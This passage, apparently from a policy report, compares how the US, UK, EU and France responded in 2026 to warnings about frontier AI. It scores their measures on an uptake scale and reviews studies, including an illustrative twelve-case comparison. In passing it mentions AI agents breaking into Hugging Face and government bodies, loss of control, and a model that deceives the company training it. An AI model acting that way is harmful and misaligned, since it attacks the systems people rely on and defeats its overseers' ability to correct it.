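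Narayan made his first full statement on 7 September, five days before the call for a slowdown. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he told Parliament about the summer's incidents, including one at AISI. He argued that known security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a team for responding to incidents involving AI agents. He announced no law on frontier models. The two programmes are new state capacity, at step 2. But they were part of a wider defence plan, so it's hard to say how much the warnings influenced them.

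The next day, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government support. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and it took no action towards a ban.

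Narayan gave an odd reason for this at the Labour conference a few weeks later. He said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and one replied that Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is not forbidden to train. Even if Narayan had been right, British people would still be exposed to a dangerous model built in California.

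His tone had changed by 12 October, when he promised in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), to "legislate wherever necessary". But *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published the same day, shows that little of this was settled. The measures it describes are all at step 2. The government was extending its use of frontier models to find security flaws in its own systems, after two pilots found and fixed over 1,000 potential flaws. AISI was testing the latest models, and officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving agents.

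The government had not yet settled on any measures that might be binding. It would "explore" changes to its cyber-security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including loss of control. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses. A reporting duty on AI developers could take Britain to step 4, but a duty on hospitals to prepare for AI attacks would not apply to developers. Ministers had not said which duty they had in mind.

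Burnham spoke about the danger much more strongly on 30 November, after AISI's directors wrote to him. Besides creating the Cabinet committee, he called for international agreement on four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public. He hopes to put these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. The second and third guardrails are close to what Amodei had asked for, but Burnham did not propose to make them law in Britain first.

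He did offer money. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say in that announcement how much would go to frontier testing. He also asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. Britain will have a voluntary arrangement if companies sign the compact, but for now it is still at step 2.

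### The EU and the Paris Call

The EU had less to add because it already had the AI Act, and the AI Office had been able to enforce the Act's duties on frontier developers since August. Amodei's embedded evaluators would go further than the independent evaluations the Office can order, because they would watch a company train its models instead of examining the results. The Act also sets no limit on the pace of progress.

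The EU responded coolly to the idea of coordination. By Constantin's account of the September call, Amodei could ask Washington for a waiver, but in Europe there was "nobody to ask". EU law can exempt an agreement between competitors if its benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Since 2004, however, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and a regulator or court can later disagree. The Commission can give informal guidance, but this is much weaker than a waiver.

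The EU's top antitrust enforcer also seems to disagree with the idea behind the request, judging by the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Amodei thinks that competition pushes companies to take risks. Antitrust officials often see companies claim that competition is harmful, and usually have good reason to doubt them. An American official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, so neither official gave the companies what they wanted.

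France acted outside the EU's institutions. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is voluntary, like the White House accord, and about as vague. It still shows a change in France since the Paris summit of 2025.

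| Government | Response | Step |
|---|---|---|
| US | Trump's rejection of a slowdown, September | 0 |
| US | White House accord, 29 September | 3 |
| UK | £115 million for two programmes, reported 7 September | 2 |
| UK | Refusal to back a ban on superintelligence, September | 0 |
| UK | Cyber-defence, testing and incident planning, 12 October | 2 |
| UK | Cabinet committee, £500 million, proposed compact, November | 2 |
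| EU institutions | No new measure on pacing; existing duties (step 4) continue | 0 |
| France and five other countries | Paris Call, 9 November | 3 |

### Why the companies' request failed in Washington

Trump's response in September suggests that industry does not decide what governments do about warnings. The heads of three of the leading American developers had publicly agreed with each other, which is rare, and senior staff at Google and Meta had signed the July statement. Trump had also been close to technology executives since his election. He still rejected the slowdown after about a day, and he has not granted the waiver.

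Defenders of the industry view can say that these companies are only part of the industry. Microsoft had organised an open letter on 24 July against restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*. Nvidia would presumably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, and investors had put enormous sums into fast growth. Trump may have listened to this larger group.

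This defence has some support. The accord that Trump did sign was acceptable to both Anthropic and Nvidia, as one would expect if the government does only what the whole industry can accept. But the July letter was about open models, not pace, and OpenAI signed it too, so it is weak evidence that hundreds of companies opposed a slowdown. This defence also removes most of the industry view's ability to predict anything. When companies disagree, someone has to choose between them, and in this case Trump did.

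Others might say that the request failed because it was hard to grant. A full exemption from antitrust law would need an act of Congress. Federal officials can promise not to sue over a particular agreement, but that promise doesn't stop private plaintiffs, like the four consumers who had already sued. A real slowdown might also have reduced America's lead over China and lowered share prices. Companies can stop a government from acting much more easily than they can make it do something difficult, and most of the industry's successes with AI bills have involved preventing action.

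This explanation is convincing for the request to slow down but not for the others. Trump could have supported research into tools for pacing AI, as the July signatories asked, without slowing anything, and he could have asked Congress to require outside evaluators. The antitrust waiver may not have been very important either. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection. The government turned down requests with small drawbacks as well as those with large ones, so the drawbacks can't be the whole explanation.

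The last reply is that the companies' call for a slowdown was insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked everyone to slow down. A leading company may gain from a rule that stops others catching up. If the call was mainly for show, its failure is weak evidence about the industry's power, because the companies weren't trying very hard to succeed.

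Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own, and none did. This is poor evidence of bad faith, though critics often cite it. Suppose two companies each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company racing alone gets 5 and the slower one gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. Both could sincerely want an agreement and still refuse to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the problem in those terms in July.

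The companies' sincerity is easier to judge from what they do when they don't need anyone's agreement. By November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have stopped at the accord. The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. Altman put off the stock-market listing, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. I think the request was probably sincere, at least from Anthropic, though that reading would be too generous if Anthropic expected such a law to hurt its rivals more than itself.

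The episode is strong evidence against the idea that leading developers can get what they want from Washington. But it is consistent with a weaker version of the industry view, in which companies set an upper limit on regulation. Trump did less than Amodei, Altman and Musk had said they would accept, and nothing in the accord went beyond what the other signatories would accept.

### What the comparison says about the other explanations

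By the end of November, Burnham had said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and Trump had said that the dangers wouldn't happen. Yet the American response reached step 3 and the British one only step 2. Burnham's concern produced no more law than Trump's indifference did. It did bring more money and staff, as Sunak's had in 2023, and those may well last longer than a one-page accord.

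Rivalry with China fits the American refusal well, since both Trump and Johnson gave it as their reason, but it fits Burnham's choice not to legislate in Britain less well. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so Burnham has no British-owned frontier company to protect in a race with China and could call for restraint with little harm to British industry.

The American midterm elections are a weak test of the view that voters determine how governments respond to warnings about AI. The White House signed its accord five weeks before polling day, which would fit a government trying to look active on an issue that worried people. But the accord also followed a series of alarming incidents, and Trump remained enthusiastic about superintelligence after the midterm defeat. Britain took the warnings more seriously than the United States did, although it had no general election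 coming.

### What differed besides the governments

The July signatories addressed only the US government, and the companies asked only the US government for an antitrust waiver. British and European officials could read both documents but were not asked to respond. Burnham also received a private warning from his own government's testing institute, and he had the institute publish it. No similar warning from CAISI's staff to Trump is publicly known.

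The governments also had different powers. Washington can stop an American developer from releasing a model, as it had shown in June. London can regulate what companies sell in Britain, but it depends on their goodwill to see unreleased models. Asking for an international compact may therefore be a sensible use of limited influence as well as a way to avoid passing a law. The EU had already passed its law, so its low score for these months reflects its starting point more than how seriously it took the warnings.

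Events at home differed too. Shortly before Burnham's statement, someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and the government said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. The attack may have influenced him as much as any letter did. In the United States, reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies appeared a few days before the White House accord.

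Looking only at the two weeks after Amodei's essay removes some of these differences but leaves very little to compare. In that time Trump rejected a slowdown and Burnham's government rejected a ban, which are different requests, and neither government would have had time to write a law even if it had wanted to.

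## What predicts whether warnings become policy

A comparison of three governments over six months is too small to show what usually turns a warning into policy. Researchers have collected much larger samples of legislators, bills and national strategies. Their studies cover AI policy in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about frontier risk, but some use stronger methods than a comparison of famous decisions allows.

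### Facts or stories

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on whether to use evidence or stories when warning politicians. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators to invite them to a webinar on AI.

Each legislator got one of six messages at random. Some messages offered expert information with a fact sheet, some told a story, and the rest only described the think tank, each with a theme of either competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for the webinar or attended it.

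*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the paper on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the plain message and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. The theme made no difference either. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the messages very probably caused the extra engagement. Few other studies of AI policy can show such a causal effect.

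These percentages are relative, so the effect may be small. If 5 in every 100 offices responded to the plain message, a 34 per cent increase would bring that to 6.7. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. Bergan measured votes, and estimated that constituents' emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised New Hampshire legislators' support by 20 percentage points. But those emails came from voters and were about a subject that was easy to understand. The AI experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and its stories weren't about losing control of a model.

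Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, which is discouraging for anyone trying to reach poorly staffed governments. States that hadn't yet passed laws on AI also engaged more, which suggests that a government's attention may be easiest to get before it has done much about AI.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019 to see which group's attention shifted first. When the public tweeted more about AI in general, or about its economic side, members of Congress tended to do the same afterwards. There was no such pattern for tweets about ethics. Schiff cautions that this timing only suggests a causal link, since both groups might have been reacting to the same news.

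### Comparing bills and strategies

National AI strategies look very similar. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) records the goals, approaches and principles in 74 of them. Seventy-one supported research and 68 endorsed the ethical use of AI, but only 23 had a goal on human rights and 15 had one on national security. Fewer than 30 concentrated on laws and regulation.

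Governments agree on ethics in general but differ on commitments that might restrict someone. The study can't show much more than this, because it covers only strategies written in English and counts a passing mention the same as a funded programme. Faveri and Bhasin also point out that two governments may adopt similar policies without either influencing the other.

American states provide more cases with similar institutions. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) studies 385 state AI bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating the effect of each condition separately. States produced many bills if they leaned Democratic and had young populations, or if they were rich and had a Democratic governor. The paper describes two barriers to action: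 a lack of money and expertise, and an ideological dislike of regulation.

But conditions that get a bill written don't necessarily get it passed. In a follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the same group found that bills tended not to pass in some types of state, including rich, Democratic-leaning ones. They speculate that the technology industry is strong enough in these rich states to stall bills, but the study didn't measure lobbying, so it can't confirm this. A bill's subject mattered too, as legislatures had passed 38.6 per cent of the bills on how government itself should manage AI, but only 15.5 per cent of those on transparency. One weakness of the study is that it counts bills legislators were still considering as "not passed".

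In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) scored eight countries, including the US, China, France and Germany, from 0 to 1 on how fully each belonged to categories such as "high income". They found that income and research capacity explained whether a country governed AI centrally better than the level of ethical risk did. If something similar is true of frontier risk, a country's capacity may predict its government's response better than the size of the danger does.

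The scores need careful interpretation, though. China scores as the most decentralised of the eight, at 0.97 against 0.88 for the US, probably because the measure includes local policies and open models. One of the three main results also depended on Sun and Chen's threshold for consistent evidence. At 0.80, rich countries with strong research tended to govern AI less centrally, but at 0.85 this held only for those that also had high ethical risk.

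### Why African governments say little about safety

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines how African governments in that position talk about AI. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten countries and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the Union.

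Every strategy heavily emphasized development. Iluobe and Selvan rated Nigeria and Morocco high on safety, six countries low, and the other five in between. When governments discussed risks, they mostly focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cyber-security and jobs. They rarely mentioned loss of control or the concentration of power.

Iluobe and Selvan think poverty only partly explains why a government would treat AI safety as a luxury. Governments short of money for electricity and hospitals may put those first, but disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm in Africa. The ratings in their paper also suggest that poverty isn't the whole explanation, since Morocco and Egypt have broadly similar incomes but got opposite ratings for safety. Iluobe and Selvan also suspect that technology companies influence which issues governments take up.

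These governments' documents can't show what predicts whether warnings become policy. The sample is small, excludes some material because of its language, and shows what governments say in public, which may differ from what they do. Ethiopia's strategy got a medium-to-high rating for safety while its leaders' speeches got a low one, so the rating depends on which document one reads. Hardly any of these governments engaged with loss of control, so comparing them can't show what would make one of them do so.

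### Twelve decisions, six conditions

None of these studies examines how frontier-risk warnings affect government measures. A small worked example shows what such a study would involve. Its numbers illustrate the method and are not findings.

The example uses twelve decisions and the uptake scale from 0 (no response) to 5 (binding rule enforced). Each of the six conditions needs a rule for when it is present:

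- **Leader:** the person with the final say had recently described AI in public as a grave danger.
- **Agency:** at least one public body is known to have wanted the work.
- **Industry:** most of the leading developers affected accepted the measure or stayed out of the fight.
- **Bill:** a bill containing the measure was already before a legislature.
- **Salience:** in a poll from around that time, at least a third of voters called AI important to their vote.
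- **Event:** in the previous six months, a sudden public event had done serious harm or shown that it was possible.

| Decision | Step | Leader | Agency | Industry | Bill | Salience | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2023 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biden's order, 2023 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, 2023 | 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
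| SB 1047, 2024 | 1 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| UK bill, left out of the programme in July 2024 | 1 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2025 | 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US export controls, 12 June 2026 | 5 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| China's framework 3.0, September 2026 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
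| US answer to the slowdown call, September 2026 | 3 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federal statute, up to December 2026 | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many of these entries are debatable. Xi Jinping counts as a convinced leader because he has spoken of unprecedented risks, although his spending suggests other priorities. Donald Trump doesn't count because he had called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing out there more than two years earlier. SB 1047 gets a 1 rather than a 0 because the governor who vetoed it also commissioned a study. The US response to the slowdown call gets a 3 for the White House accord, but it would get a 0 if we scored only whether Trump agreed to slow down.

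Five of the twelve decisions reached step 4 or above. For each condition, the calculation compares the share of decisions that reached this level with and without the condition. For example, three of the five cases with a bill already moving through the legislature ended in a binding rule (60 per cent), compared with two of the seven cases without one (29 per cent).

| Condition | Share at step 4 or above when present | Share when absent |
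|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Agency | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Industry | 3 of 8 (38%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Bill | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Salience | 0 of 2 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Event | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

Four of the five cases with a recent event are decisions made in Washington in 2026, so the column for events mostly measures how the federal government that year differed from everyone else. This is one reason to doubt the literal reading of the table, that a moving bill helps and everything else does harm.

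Even the result for bills could easily be luck. There are 792 ways to distribute the five binding outcomes among the twelve cases, and in 246 of them at least three fall on the five cases with a bill. Random assignment would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to bills about 31 per cent of the time.

### Changing two entries

Two of the most doubtful entries in the table are those for the European rules and the June export controls. The table lists industry as opposing the European rules because Mistral and Aleph Alpha fought them. But the heavier duties first covered American developers, not these two companies, and most leading developers later signed the code of practice, so "Yes" would also be a reasonable entry.

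The June directive has a 5 because the government forced two models off the market. If it was really punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, no warning caused it and it should get a 0. That reading has some problems, but nobody outside the government can rule it out. Changing both entries leaves four binding outcomes and gives these shares:

| Condition | Share at step 4 or above when present | Share when absent |
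|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Agency | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Industry | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Bill | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Salience | 0 of 2 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Event | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The second calculation reverses the result for industry. In the first, binding rules were slightly more common when developers fought them. In the second, no binding rule passed without the industry's acceptance, which looks like strong support for the view that industry decides. Only the analytical choices changed between the two. Both sets of choices are defensible, so a researcher who preferred either conclusion could reach it by using one set and not mentioning the other.

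Comparing similar cases in pairs is a little more informative than comparing shares, but it gives conflicting results for the agency column. In the original coding, SB 1047 and SB 53 differ only in the industry column, and only SB 53, which developers tolerated, became law. SB 1047 and the European rules differ only in the agency column, and only the European rules, which had a willing agency, became law. The British institute and Biden's order also differ only in the agency column, but the one without a willing agency went further.

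### Why more careful coding wouldn't be enough

Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and the twelve decisions cover only 11 of them. Twelve cases are far too few to tell, for example, whether a moving bill helps only when the industry accepts it or whether each condition has its own effect. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, compares the same four governments and notes that their cultural, political and economic differences limit direct comparison.

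The cases aren't independent either. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after SB 1047 failed, and New York then amended the RAISE Act to match SB 53. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes a "Sacramento effect" as other states take up similar bills on frontier models. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s to counting societies as separate evidence when they might have copied their customs from one another. California and New York therefore count as fewer than two independent cases, as do the June order and the export controls, which came from the same administration ten days apart.

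Hindsight affects the rules themselves. Under the industry rule, a measure gets a "Yes" if most developers accepted it, and it's hard to write such a rule without remembering that SB 1047 failed. If a split among developers were enough, SB 1047 would get a "Yes", because Anthropic tentatively supported it. The choice of date can also change an answer. The British bill has no recent event if the decision is dated to July 2024, but it has one if the decision is dated to May 2026, when the King's Speech left the bill out again, because Anthropic had revealed Mythos a month earlier.

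Salience figures are especially easy to distort because pollsters ask about salience in such different ways. A consistent measure would help. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) offers one for 33 parliaments, in which AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. It measures politicians' attention rather than voters', and a growing share of the speech about AI concerns work, so it would still be a rough guide to concern about frontier risk.

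The most serious problem may be that the twelve cases are in the table because people had heard of them, and people had heard of them largely because of how they turned out. Only 2.9 per cent of the state AI bills in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) were about frontier and foundation models, and another 5.4 per cent were about AI safety. Hardly anyone outside the legislatures that considered these bills could name the ones that died in committee.

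Published studies often choose cases in similar ways. Jacobson and colleagues took their four legislative debates from a list of 19 AI laws that had passed, so their study can show how bills succeed but not whether failed bills followed the same path. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) covers eight jurisdictions picked for contrast and explicitly warns that they don't represent governments in general.

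Including the missing cases can reverse the result. Suppose the first table also included ten governments that did nothing and had none of the six conditions, which is roughly the position of several countries in Iluobe and Selvan's study. The share of binding rules with a willing agency would stay at 33 per cent, but the share without one would fall from 50 to 19 per cent. A willing agency, a convinced leader and a compliant industry would then all look like advantages.

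A better study would start from a complete list, such as every frontier-AI bill introduced in any American state. The people coding the conditions would use only documents from before each decision, and ideally wouldn't know the outcome. This is feasible for the states, but the results would be weak evidence about national governments, which have different powers and have to consider foreign rivals.

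Those rivals also complicate the leader column. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If both think that losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. A warning could fully convince a president in this middle range and still produce no visible restraint until it had also convinced the rival. This would appear in the table as a case in which belief made no difference.

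### When the measure misses the danger

The uptake scale also doesn't show whether a policy addresses the danger people warned about. In 2026 the most prominent warnings were about AI escaping control, but governments mostly responded with cyber-security measures, as in the US order of 2 June and most of Britain's firm commitments that autumn. This continued the turn towards national security that GIGA, a German research institute, saw in both countries around the time of the Paris summit.

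Part of the reason is that cyber-security already has agencies, budgets and laws. Officials can also count the flaws they fix, but nobody can count the times a model didn't escape. A more sympathetic explanation is that governments can't order companies to use a solution that may not exist yet.

Not knowing how to make a powerful model safe only partly excuses a government's inaction, because it can still require developers to report incidents, admit outside evaluators or slow down. The EU, California and New York have already passed laws that require incident reporting.

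Better cyber-security would help with loss of control by leaving agents like those that broke into Hugging Face fewer systems to break into. It would help much less with a model that deceives the company training it, because that company has already given the model access to its computers.

Allowing for fit would change the worked example again. The June directive barred foreigners from two models, so it would no longer count as a binding rule on loss of control, even if a sincere warning caused it. The European rules would still count because they cover loss of control. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are harder to judge because their effect depends largely on what companies put in their own safety protocols.

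The White House would almost certainly have issued the June order even if the only warnings had been about hackers. The order deserves its score of 3 as a response to those warnings, but it should probably get a 0 as a response to the warnings about losing control of AI.
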